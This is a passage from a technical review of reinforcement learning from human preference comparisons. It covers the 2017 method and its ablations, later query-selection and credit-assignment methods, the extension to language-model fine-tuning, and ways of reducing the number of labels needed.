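In *Enduro*, a racing game, by contrast, the agent trained on human answers beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the true score, and did about as well as another standard algorithm. An agent that tries actions at random rarely overtakes a car, so the true score and labels based on it give little guidance. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. On both Ant and *Enduro*, people helped most where they judged by something other than the official reward.

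### Tasks without a score

The method is meant for tasks that have no official reward. In the best-known example, a researcher used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach the Hopper robot to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so the 900 pairs came to 45 minutes of video, about 1% of the agent's practice time.

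The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, combining backward roll, height and two other measurements. It worked, but OpenAI describes the result as much less elegant.

With 800 comparisons, another simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg. An *Enduro* agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers made all of these comparisons themselves. These tasks have no true reward to measure success against, so the evidence is a set of videos, but anyone can see from a video whether a robot has done a backflip.

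Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further would gain little. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment. These figures apply only if the rater needs no expertise and the agent practises in a simulator. Practice on a physical robot would cost far more.

### Removing one part at a time

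To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time, using synthetic labels throughout. In the most revealing test, they asked all the questions at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved bizarrely. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

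Leike and colleagues explain that this happens because the agent, as it improves, reaches situations that no rater has compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of its predictions are too high, and the agent is trained towards those situations. If raters were asked for comparisons throughout training, they would see the endless rallies and could mark them down. A reward learned from comparisons alone is therefore reliable only near behaviour that someone has compared, which may also help to explain the poor Hopper results from a fixed collection.

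On the robot tasks, matching the results from clips with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Raters needed a while to understand even a short clip, but once clips were long enough, the time to judge them grew in proportion to their length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

The researchers also trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, which a program supplied. A total contains more information than a comparison, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. This is probably because rewards vary greatly in size, which makes totals hard to predict, while a comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

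Choosing questions by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues also plotted results without the ensemble and without the penalty on large weights, but drew no conclusions from them.

### Better questions

According to Muslimani and colleagues, most later methods kept the 2017 framework and added ways to use fewer comparisons or to train the agent better. Choosing comparisons by disagreement was an obvious part to replace. Christiano and colleagues themselves called it crude and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer was worth. It ignores whether either clip shows anything useful, and it can only choose among behavior the agent has already produced.

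*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed both what the agent does and what the program asks about. The agent learns to predict how the environment will respond to its actions and uses these predictions to plan. It simulates many sequences of actions and scores each by its expected reward, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and what will happen after the plan ends. Then it takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and plans again. This leads it towards behaviour that looks promising but that it cannot yet evaluate well, and clips of this behaviour are used in new questions.

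To score a pair of clips, the program takes each reward network's probability that the first clip will win, and adds the average of these probabilities to their standard deviation. It ranks candidates from its whole store of past behaviour. Predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% give a score of 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83, while predictions of 85%, 90% and 95% give 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94. The program would therefore select the second pair for comparison, even though the networks' predictions for it are close together. The rule gives up some information to favour clips that are predicted to win.

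This seems to have been a good trade-off in tests with synthetic labels. Nabail and colleagues used ten tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and averaged the success rate over all of training. Their method reached 76%, while two earlier methods and a version of their own planner without the bonuses or the new question rule reached between 61% and 63%. With the planning bonuses but not the question rule, the rate was 69%, so about half of the improvement over the plain planner came from better questions. Their question rule also beat disagreement on the harder tasks where they compared question rules directly.

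These results address the complaint about disagreement, and the reward still came only from comparisons. The agent had no demonstrations, earlier experience or reward model from other tasks. But it still used many comparisons, from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 answers would take a person 8 to 14 hours, and the average success rate with the hammer was only 30%. With camera images instead of direct measurements, the results were mixed, and older methods without planning did better on one of two tasks.

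### One answer for many steps

A more basic objection is the temporal credit assignment problem. The rater judges a whole clip, but the agent trains on the reward for each step. Suppose a three-step clip has a summed reward of 3. The steps could be worth 1 each, or 3, 0 and 0, or −5, 4 and 4. All three predict the same answers about the clip, but the last would teach the agent to avoid the first step.

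Comparisons of varied clips should narrow the possibilities. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, found that with a few hundred comparisons, the values for single steps were still unreliable. Their method fits a score to each action, called an advantage, which measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula as usual, but never train the policy on the score of a single step. Instead, they add up the scores over each clip in a fixed collection and train the policy to copy the clips, giving more weight to those with higher sums:

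$$\text{weight of clip } \tau \propto e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the clip's summed score, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best clips. If $\lambda$ is 1, every action in a clip with a sum of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as an action in a clip with a sum of 0.

Taranovic and colleagues compared this with training on the same kind of scores one step at a time. They used ten Meta-World tasks and synthetic labels, with two types of network for the scores:

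| Policy training | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clips | 51–52% success | 78% success |
| Single steps | 40–44% success | 63–67% success |

Behavioural cloning, which uses no scores, reached 46% and 57%. With only 50 comparisons, training on single-step scores was therefore worse than not using the scores.

In another test, they fitted the scores to clips of 64 steps and then trained the policy on shorter and shorter pieces. Success fell from 78% with all 64 steps to 64% with 8-step pieces. They also checked how well the trained policies preserved an expert policy's ranking of the clips. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was low even after training on whole clips, at 0.22, and was 0.05 after training on single steps.

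The method also worked with a small amount of human data. Ten people each made 50 comparisons for two of the tasks. The better version of the method opened a door 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best competing method. The success rates were only two points apart for pressing a button, at 57% and 55%.

The tests favoured whole clips in one respect, because the clips came from four policies of different skill and so each tended to be good or bad throughout. If a clip mixes good and bad actions, a single weight rewards both, and Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that finer weights would then be better. The tests also used a fixed collection, whereas in the 2017 method an agent with a badly wrong reward for some step would act on it, and the rater might see the result and correct it. So the objection is strongest where comparisons are few and nobody can ask for more. In *PAWS*,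 the success of step-by-step training fell most as clips grew from one step to about 16 and stayed low for longer clips, so the 2017 clips, at 15 to 60 steps, were not short enough to avoid the objection.

### From clips to written answers

In 2019 the method moved from robots to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed raters a prompt and four possible continuations and asked them to pick the best. Offering four instead of two makes better use of the time a rater spends reading the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to four options, with the chance of choosing each one equal to its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths.

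The reward model started as a copy of the language model, with a new output that gives a single number. This meant it had already learned a lot about language before the first comparison, unlike the 2017 networks, which learned from comparisons alone.

Ziegler and colleagues also had to stop the trained model from drifting into text that scored well but read badly. They subtracted a penalty from the learned reward:

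$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the learned reward. The model in training gives the response probability $\pi$, the original model gives it probability $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. The penalty helps keep the text coherent and keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that raters have compared.

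With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a chosen style, and raters preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Collecting all the labels at the start worked as well as collecting them throughout training. For summaries, which took 60,000 labels, timing mattered again. On one of two sets of texts, raters preferred the model trained on labels collected throughout training 71% of the time over the model trained on labels collected at the start, whose summaries were often inaccurate.

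The summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the text. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate.

Later models relied less on copying and covered more tasks. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human comparisons that outperformed a 12-billion-weight model trained only to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters preferred the largest resulting model to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time.

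In this form of training, the model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response once, and the episode ends. The whole response counts as a single step, so the sum of rewards in the 2017 formula becomes one number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard practice, in which the loss applies only to the reward model's output at the last token and the program discards the outputs at all the others. The reward model no longer has to divide a judgment among many steps, but the reinforcement learning algorithm must still work out which of perhaps hundreds of tokens led to the score.

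The Bradley-Terry loss is still the most common one for reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but it now plays a smaller part in training language models. The November 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists three kinds of training that follow the initial training on large amounts of text: imitating good answers, learning from human preferences, and learning from rewards that a program can verify, such as a reward for correctly answering a maths problem.

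*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, because they are nearly free, always give the same score and are harder to exploit than a learned reward. That leaves learned rewards for tasks such as open-ended helpfulness, where no program can check the answer. Even for these tasks, some developers now break the overall judgment into a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubrics, presents them as a remedy for reward models that give a single, unexplained score. A rubric resembles the designer's list of features, but its author can write it in ordinary language.

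## Task knowledge that remained in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues wanted the rater's answers to be the agent's only source of information about its task. A simulator can reveal the task even when the official reward is hidden, so they also altered the robot tasks and the games. The paper's appendices list these alterations and reprint the instructions for contractors, so readers can check how far the agent learned from comparisons alone.

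### Endings that reveal the task

In the usual version of some robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over. If an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, its return is the number of steps before it falls. It will therefore learn to keep its balance, even though the reward function contains no information about balance. With a reward of −1 at every step, it would learn to fall over as quickly as possible.

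Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured this effect on Hopper, the one-legged robot. In the kind of imitation learning they studied, a network estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the demonstrator rather than the agent, and the agent's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. When they left the network untrained and fixed its output at 0.5, the agent earned 0.69 for every step. It used no demonstrations, yet it reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of an expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Hopper's official reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up, so the agent could earn much of that return just by not falling.

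The same formula hurt performance when the task was to finish quickly. An agent controlling a simulated arm had to reach a block or push it next to another one. It failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, because finishing would have stopped the rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by also learning a reward for the state after a run has ended, so that the agent could learn from the demonstrations whether ending was good.

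*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same pattern. Agents whose rewards were always positive kept going until the time limit and failed to learn the task. Always-negative rewards worked better when completing the task was the only way to end a run. When there were other ways to end it, agents ended the run sooner but succeeded less often.

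Games have the same problem. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 at death is enough to get a high score in *Breakout*, where a longer game brings more points.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tested how episode endings affect the 2017 method, using a task with three states. The agent can move between two of them for ten steps or go to the third, which ends the run. In one version every step gives a reward of 1, so staying earns 10 and leaving at the first chance earns 2. In the other version every step gives a reward of −1, so leaving is best. Across 15 runs with synthetic labels, some agents found the best policy and others did no better than chance. Every step within a version has the same reward, so two clips of equal length always tie, and the comparisons contained no information about whether to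 stay. The result depended on the reward network's random initial values.

Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing the endings. Every robot run lasted the same length of time, whether or not the robot fell. In the Atari games, play still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game was over. Their list of standard Atari settings includes treating a lost life as the end of a run, which seems to conflict with this, but that setting may apply only to the agents trained on the true score. They did not report how much removing the endings changed their agents' performance. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length runs became common partly because comparisons of summed rewards cannot determine what to do when runs vary in length.

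### Scores and motor forces

An Atari screen also shows the score, and an agent could in principle read its reward from it. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider* and the speedometer in *Enduro*.

Later work supports this precaution. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward from screens with the score visible, then blurred one part of the image at a time to see which parts mattered. In *Seaquest* the score display mattered most. Any change in the digits meant that the player had just scored, so the network did not have to read them. In *Breakout* the ball mattered most, but only because the score display changes one step after the reward, too late to help predict it.

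Without the score display, the *Seaquest* network's predictions became noisy, and an agent trained on them scored 540, down from 712 with the display. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without it, scoring 934 instead of 1,746, so the noisy predictions may not explain the whole drop. The networks had learned from exact rewards, and nobody knows whether networks trained on comparisons would also have relied on the display, but covering the score is an easy precaution.

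Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the official robot rewards. Raters cannot see torques in a video, so removing the penalty made the official reward a fairer standard for judging human answers. For the same reason, raters who watch videos cannot teach a robot to avoid large torques, except where the strain shows in how it moves.

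### What the designers still supplied

Engineers had already chosen the measurements that described each robot, so the robot agents did not have to work from camera images. The official rewards used distances, positions and velocities that were easy to compute from those measurements. If the goal is to move right, for example, most of the reward may depend on a single input, the robot's forward speed.

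The official rewards were second-degree polynomials, which are weighted sums of these inputs, their squares and their products in pairs. With 20 inputs, such a polynomial has 231 weights, far more than a designer's short list of features would need, but few enough that 700 comparisons might plausibly determine them. The neural network was not designed to assume that the reward had this form. Still, a test on rewards this simple is weak evidence of how well the method works when the inputs are less convenient. The Atari games are a better test because the network received only pixels.

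Freire and colleagues tested the 2017 method with less convenient inputs. Their agent had to reach the centre of a small grid and stay there, and its inputs were its two coordinates and some random values. As the number of random values increased from 5 to 500, the best runs got worse. Average performance was highest with 50, possibly because some randomness kept the agent exploring, which produced more varied clips.

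The task knowledge in the rules for ending the robots' episodes also remained. Somebody had decided which heights and angles counted as a fall, and Christiano and colleagues turned these limits into a penalty in the official reward. They did something similar for most of the games when they used synthetic labels. The agent had to learn the penalty from the answers to comparisons, which is how they wanted it to learn everything about the task. But a synthetic label is only as informative as the reward used to generate it, and engineers had already put considerable thought into these rewards.

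The settings of the learning algorithms came from earlier work on tasks with known rewards. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues scaled the learned reward so that they could reuse the settings that worked with the real reward. For the robots, they adjusted one setting, the bonus for varied actions, which they made ten times smaller for Swimmer than for the other robots. Finding settings that work is much harder on a task without an official reward.

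Christiano and colleagues trained the backflip and the other new behaviours with the same settings as before, which is some evidence that the settings did not need to be tuned for each goal. However, the robots and the game were also the same as before, and a new robot might still need new settings.

The choice of clip length also depends on the kind of task. A clip of one or two seconds is long enough to show a hop or a shot at an enemy ship, but too short to show whether someone is cleaning a table well. A designer can still choose the length for a new task without knowing the reward, by timing raters as Christiano and colleagues did.

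### What the raters had to know

The contractors received much more information about each task than the algorithm did. Their instructions for Ant, the four-legged robot, gave first priority to standing upright or, failing that, to keeping the robot's centre as high as possible. If both robots were upright or neither was, the contractors were to choose the one moving faster to the right. For Hopper, the first priority was moving right, and height was the tiebreaker.

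Some instructions also covered how to combine the moments of a clip into one judgment. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. Raters were told that being near for a while and then far away is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. A penalty on the square of the distance would give this ranking, since distances of 0 and 2 add up to a penalty of 4, while two steps at distance 1 add up to 2. A penalty on the distance itself would make the two clips equal. The instruction therefore gave raters information about the shape of the reward as well as its goal.

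The contractors first had to play each Atari game for five minutes, because short clips often don't make the aim clear. They also got a line or two on what was good and what was "very bad". In *Seaquest*, for example, shooting fish and submarines was good, and running out of air was very bad.

Raters had to follow one rule for every robot and game: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Many people would mark down a *Breakout* clip that ends with the ball about to slip past the paddle, but this rule forbids it because the player has not lost the ball yet. Atari raters also had to ignore how many lives an agent had left and which level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they had to treat its play as average.

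The algorithm also counts only the rewards inside the two clips, so the rule steers people towards the algorithm's preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained raters to follow a particular model or reworded the question, and found that such steering can work.

The knowledge a person needs is therefore separate from the knowledge the algorithm needs. In the delivery-van study, Knox and colleagues taught participants every price in the van's world, in dollars, and had them drive the van on practice maps. The participants then compared clips and took a test on the task. The learning algorithm had the six features but none of the prices. The participants thus knew the entire reward function, and the experiment tested whether the algorithm could recover it from their comparisons.

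Teaching people a task isn't always easy. Knox and colleagues kept the answers of only 50 of their 143 participants. They discarded the answers of 58 because of their test results, and of another 35 because they had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one.

Raters in more recent experiments still receive information about the task. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers received a description of the task and a practice round, and the screen showed each clip's total reward to help with close calls. Raters could not be shown these totals for a task that has no official reward.

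### Instructions in place of rewards

A critic could say that all this makes the method task-specific. "Move right, and break ties by height" is close to a reward function written in English. Christiano and colleagues knew the official rewards of the standard tasks when they wrote the instructions, so the experiments with contractors partly tested whether people could pass on an already defined goal.

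The Ant task best supports the criticism that the experiments still relied on task knowledge. Training on human answers worked better there than training on synthetic labels, apparently because the human raters were instructed to prefer upright robots. Some of the improvement therefore came from a decision, specific to this robot, to prioritize standing upright.

The usual reply is that an instruction is much easier to write than a reward function. To put "standing upright" into a formula, a designer has to choose the sensor readings, decide how far the robot may lean, and set the size of the bonus for standing relative to the reward for speed. A rater needs only the words, because people already know what standing looks like. A rater can also object to strange behaviour that the instructions didn't cover and that a fixed formula would keep rewarding.

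In *Enduro*, giving the agent a different task may require changing only one sentence in the instructions for comparing trajectories. The ordinary instruction was to pass as many cars as possible and avoid being passed. For the version in which the agent stays level with other cars, the instruction was to avoid both passing and being passed. The learning algorithm, its inputs and its settings could stay the same. However, the researchers made the comparisons for the second version themselves, so it did not test whether contractors could teach the new task from that sentence.

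Instructions can have gaps too. Those in the 2019 work on summaries, for example, had no rule against copying. Writing a good instruction requires anticipating some of what the agent might do, although less than writing a good reward does.

The reply is convincing about what the raters need to know, but it doesn't apply to what the designers gave the algorithm. A robot with no noise sensor has the same problem as a learner whose feature list omits noise, however good the raters' instructions are.

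## The case for general prior knowledge

In the 2017 backflip experiment, the rater watched about 1% of the robot's practice. The reward model learned nothing from the other 99%, even though that practice showed how the robot's body moves and which actions lead to which positions. A learner that already understood the body would still need human answers to find out that the rater wants a backflip, but it should need fewer of them. On this view, the designer should give the learner knowledge that would help on any task, rather than list what matters in one task, as with hand-designed features.

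Every such method replaces some of the answers with an assumption about the environment or about how people judge clips, and the assumption can be false.

### Exploring before the first question

Clips of an untrained agent are hard to compare, because it mostly twitches or falls over. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the agent explore before the rater answers anything. In this phase the agent's reward for reaching a state $s$ is

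$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states it has already visited. A state in unfamiliar territory has distant neighbours, so it earns more. If the distance grows from 0.1 to 1, the reward rises by 2.3. The agent learns to spread its states widely, and the first clips then show more varied behaviour. The distance depends on which measurements describe the state, so the engineers' choice of inputs matters here too.

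*PEBBLE* also stores the agent's steps and learns from them repeatedly, whereas the policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 learned from recent behaviour and then discarded it. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so the program recomputes all of them after each update. This takes computing time but requires no extra answers from the rater and no new assumptions about the rater.

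The benchmark experiments with simulated walking robots used 400 to 1,400 synthetic labels. The researchers also taught new behaviours, using 50 or 200 of their own answers for each. The Hopper robot learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. A backflip has no official score, so this comparison is only a rough measure of the reduction.

Robot arms needed far more labels. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) report in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that *PEBBLE* used 25,000 synthetic labels to learn to open a drawer, and that the exploration phase helped arms little. A running robot can quickly try out much of what its body can do, but an arm has to reach a particular object and handle it, which rarely happens by chance.

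Existing recordings can also provide useful initial training for the reward model. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor first train the model on unscored recordings of poor behaviour, assuming that all of it deserves the lowest possible reward. The procedure is the same for every task, but someone must know that the behaviour is poor for the task at hand. For example, a recording of an arm pushing a drawer shut is a bad example only if the task is to open the drawer.

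### Predicting what happens next

A standard reward network scores each step separately and trains only on clips that the rater has compared, so it has to learn from those comparisons that two different motor commands have the same result. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) lets the network learn this from unlabelled experience.

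The network encodes the state and the action together as a list of numbers. One small part of the network uses this list to predict the encoding of the next state, and another uses it to compute the reward. Predicting the next state requires no human feedback, so the network can learn to do this from every step the agent has taken. The assumption is that people judge actions by their outcomes, so actions with similar outcomes should have similar rewards.

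Metcalf and colleagues added this to *PEBBLE* and tested two versions. One trains the predicted encoding of the next state to match the real one, and the other trains the model to pick the real next state out of a batch. The table gives the agent's return as a share of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. All labels were synthetic.

| Robot | 50 labels, without prediction | 50 labels, with prediction | 500 labels, without prediction | 500 labels, with prediction |
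|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 21% | 62–66% | 74% | 86–90% |
| Four-legged walker | 38% | 65–83% | 56% | 110% |
| Cheetah | 35% | 63–70% | 86% | 88–94% |

For the two-legged walker, 100 labels without prediction gave only 34%, so 50 labels with prediction did as well as between 100 and 500 without it. The benefit was less reliable when Metcalf and colleagues added prediction to the 2017 method. With 50 labels, the two-legged walker improved from 51% to 58%, but the cheetah got slightly worse.

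### Deciding which moments deserve credit

A three-step clip with a summed reward of 3 could have step rewards of 1, 1 and 1 or of −5, 4 and 4, and comparisons of whole clips don't show which. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, use a world model to choose between such possibilities. A world model is a network that predicts the next state from what came before. Theirs is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it gives each earlier step an attention weight that indicates how much the prediction relied on that step.

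Once a clip is complete, the program takes these weights, $\alpha_t$, and uses them to share out the total reward $\hat{G}$ that the reward model currently predicts for the clip. Each step's target is $\alpha_t\hat{G}$. The full loss adds the distance from these targets to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat{r}_t - \alpha_t\hat{G}\big)^2$$

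Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward for step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. If the weights for the three-step clip are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the targets are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.8. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, rewards of 1, 1 and 1 then add 0.32 to the loss, while rewards of −5, 4 and 4 add 15.9.

The second term contains no information about which clip is better. When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that only this term counted, the agent learned nothing. They also assume that the steps most useful for predicting what follows are the ones that decided the rater's answer. They base this assumption on psychological research showing that people attend selectively when they evaluate behaviour.

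With synthetic labels on six Meta-World tasks, the method averaged 66% of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 56% for *PEBBLE*. On three locomotion tasks, the corresponding figures for return were 59% and 48%. In the best cases, the method reached 80% success with half as many labels as the alternatives needed. When it shared the reward equally among the steps, it did only about as well as *PEBBLE*, so the attention weights themselves seem to have helped. On a window-opening task, the method did better with 20% of the labels wrong than *PEBBLE* did with none wrong.

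The formula works poorly when a clip is partly good and partly bad, because attention weights are never negative and so all the targets in a clip have the same sign. If a robot arm grasps a cup well and then drops it, the targets cannot be positive for the grasp and negative for the drop. The learner has to correct this using comparisons with other clips.

### Constraints on the shape of the reward

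The earlier paper *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) used two soft constraints, which are extra loss terms that the rater's answers can outweigh. One is an early form of the attention method. The other comes from a second network that takes both clips as input and predicts the rater's answer. The program measures how strongly each state affects that prediction and pushes the rewards to match. This helps when a clip wins only because something bad happens in the other one, since the ordinary loss would also raise the rewards of the winner's unremarkable steps.

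The constraints were tested on an eight-by-eight grid, where the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. With an error-free synthetic rater, the method needed 40 comparisons and *PEBBLE* needed 96.

Much of that saving seems to come from the sign of the rewards. After 40 comparisons, *PEBBLE* correctly gave lower rewards further from the goal, but its rewards were positive everywhere. If reaching the goal ends the run, positive rewards can teach an agent to avoid the goal, as in the imitation experiments with badly chosen endings. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, both methods found the best policy. It isn't clear why the constraints fixed the sign, because for clips of equal length, adding the same amount to every step's reward changes neither the ordinary loss nor the two extra terms.

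The best version also described each state with eight symbols, such as "at the top edge". The symbols come from a person or from a formal description of the environment, and one of them, "at the bottom right corner", described the goal. Someone who moved the goal to the middle of the grid would probably want to add a symbol for it, so this version is partly task-specific, judged by what must change for a new task. The version without symbols needs no such change and still reached the goal, although it recovered the rewards less accurately. Next-state prediction and the 2024 method don't need task-specific changes either.

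### Learning from earlier tasks

Opening a window has a lot in common with opening a door, so a reward model for one should be a good start on the other. Hejna and Sadigh use meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly. If $\psi$ stands for the starting weights and $D_i$ for the comparisons from earlier task $i$, the program solves

$$\min_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i),\ D_i\big)$$

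The expression $\psi - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i)$ gives the weights after one training step of size $\eta$ on task $i$. The starting weights $\psi$ need to perform well only after a small adjustment to each task. On a new task, whenever more answers arrive, the program resets the model to the starting weights and refits it to all the answers so far.

In one test, each of the ten earlier tasks was to run at a different speed, and the new task was to run at 1.5 metres per second. About 100 synthetic labels were enough, while 1,000 were far from enough for *PEBBLE*. The extra assumption fits this test very well, because the new task differs from the old ones only in its target speed.

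The arm tasks were a harder test. After training on ten Meta-World tasks, the method learned most of six new ones with a twentieth of the labels that *PEBBLE* used. But the pre-training used 6,000 synthetic labels for each of 25 variations of every earlier task, or 1.5 million labels in total. On the drawer-opening task, the method saved about 24,000 labels. At that rate, the robot would have to learn more than 60 new tasks before the labels saved outnumbered those used in pre-training. Synthetic labels take almost no effort to produce, but only for tasks that already have a reward function.

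Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method with people. An expert trained agents on four tasks, and three more users, all familiar with robot learning, trained a simulated two-joint arm with 48 answers per policy. For all four people, the pre-trained model did better on that arm than *PEBBLE*. The pre-trained model began to do worse when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. On the Meta-World tasks, the expert also found the questions easier, because the pre-trained reward drew the arm towards objects and this made the clips more distinct.

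*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* uses meta-learning to adapt the policy instead of the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh chose to adapt the reward model because fitting it to human comparisons is much easier than reinforcement learning.

### No answers about the new task

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, go further and collect no answers on the new task. They use 100 human answers from each earlier task, usually with two or three such tasks. A network encodes every clip as a list of numbers, and the program subtracts one clip's list from the other's to describe how the two differ. A second network compresses the result, and its training keeps whatever predicts the answer and removes statistical differences between tasks.

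On the new task, the program matches unlabelled pairs of clips to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. Here the mismatch is small when the pairs have similar positions within their own collections. The program then labels each new pair by a weighted vote of its matches. If 70% of the matching weight comes from pairs in which the first clip won, it labels the first clip as the winner with a confidence of 0.7. It lowers this confidence if the new pair looks unlike anything in the earlier tasks, and gives uncertain labels less weight when it trains the reward model.

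In simulation, this approach matched or beat agents trained on synthetic labels for the new task itself. Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly with the same small set of earlier answers, even when it also had 100 human answers on the new task. The first approach's success rate fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the earlier answers concerned a different robot. After training in simulation, a real arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and put an object in a container in 6 of 10. With an older transfer method, it stacked cubes in 2 attempts and placed the object in 1.

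An agent can learn a task nobody has described to it. Wang and colleagues found that their network ranked clips higher if the arm made progress towards the object, took a direct path and moved smoothly. These qualities are useful in most arm tasks, and much of the rest can be inferred from the simulated scene, since there is little to do with an open drawer except close it. But the method has no input for what a person wants, so two people with opposite wishes for the same scene would get the same robot behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about something absent from all the earlier tasks remain an open problem.

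General knowledge about movement is safer when a separate reward defines the goal. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model to recognise natural hand movements. Five people compared videos of simulated robot hands and chose the more human-like movement, giving 1,000 answers in each round. The model receives only the positions and commands of the finger joints, so it has no information about what the hand is holding. The learned reward is added to a hand-written one that defines each task. After four rounds, people preferred the resulting movements 22.3% more often than the original ones.

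### When the general knowledge is wrong

Enough comparisons can correct most of these assumptions, because the answers still train the reward model. But general knowledge has the most influence when there are few answers to correct it.

Suppose a robot arm carries coffee across a table, and its owner doesn't want the mug to pass over a laptop. The arm moves the same way above the laptop as it does elsewhere, so training a network to predict movement does little to make it represent how close the mug is to the laptop. A world model is also unlikely to give the moment of crossing extra weight. The method from 2024 could even move credit away from that moment, towards the grasp. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that what is important in the world model may not be important to a person, and that people may differ.

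Their experiments cannot show how serious this is, because the synthetic labels came from official rewards for tasks such as running and opening doors. Those rewards depend on movements that a world model has to predict anyway. The same is true of the experiments on next-state prediction.

Even on such tasks, next-state prediction sometimes failed. One of Metcalf and colleagues' two versions collapsed on both of the Meta-World tasks they tried. They suspect that the states in Meta-World are so similar by the measure they used that the network could repeat the current state as its prediction. With 10,000 labels, the other version improved the result for sweeping an object into a hole from 28% to 47%, but did not improve the result for pressing a button. Here too the network may have had a shortcut, because the position of the goal differs between runs and so identifies which run a state belongs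 to.

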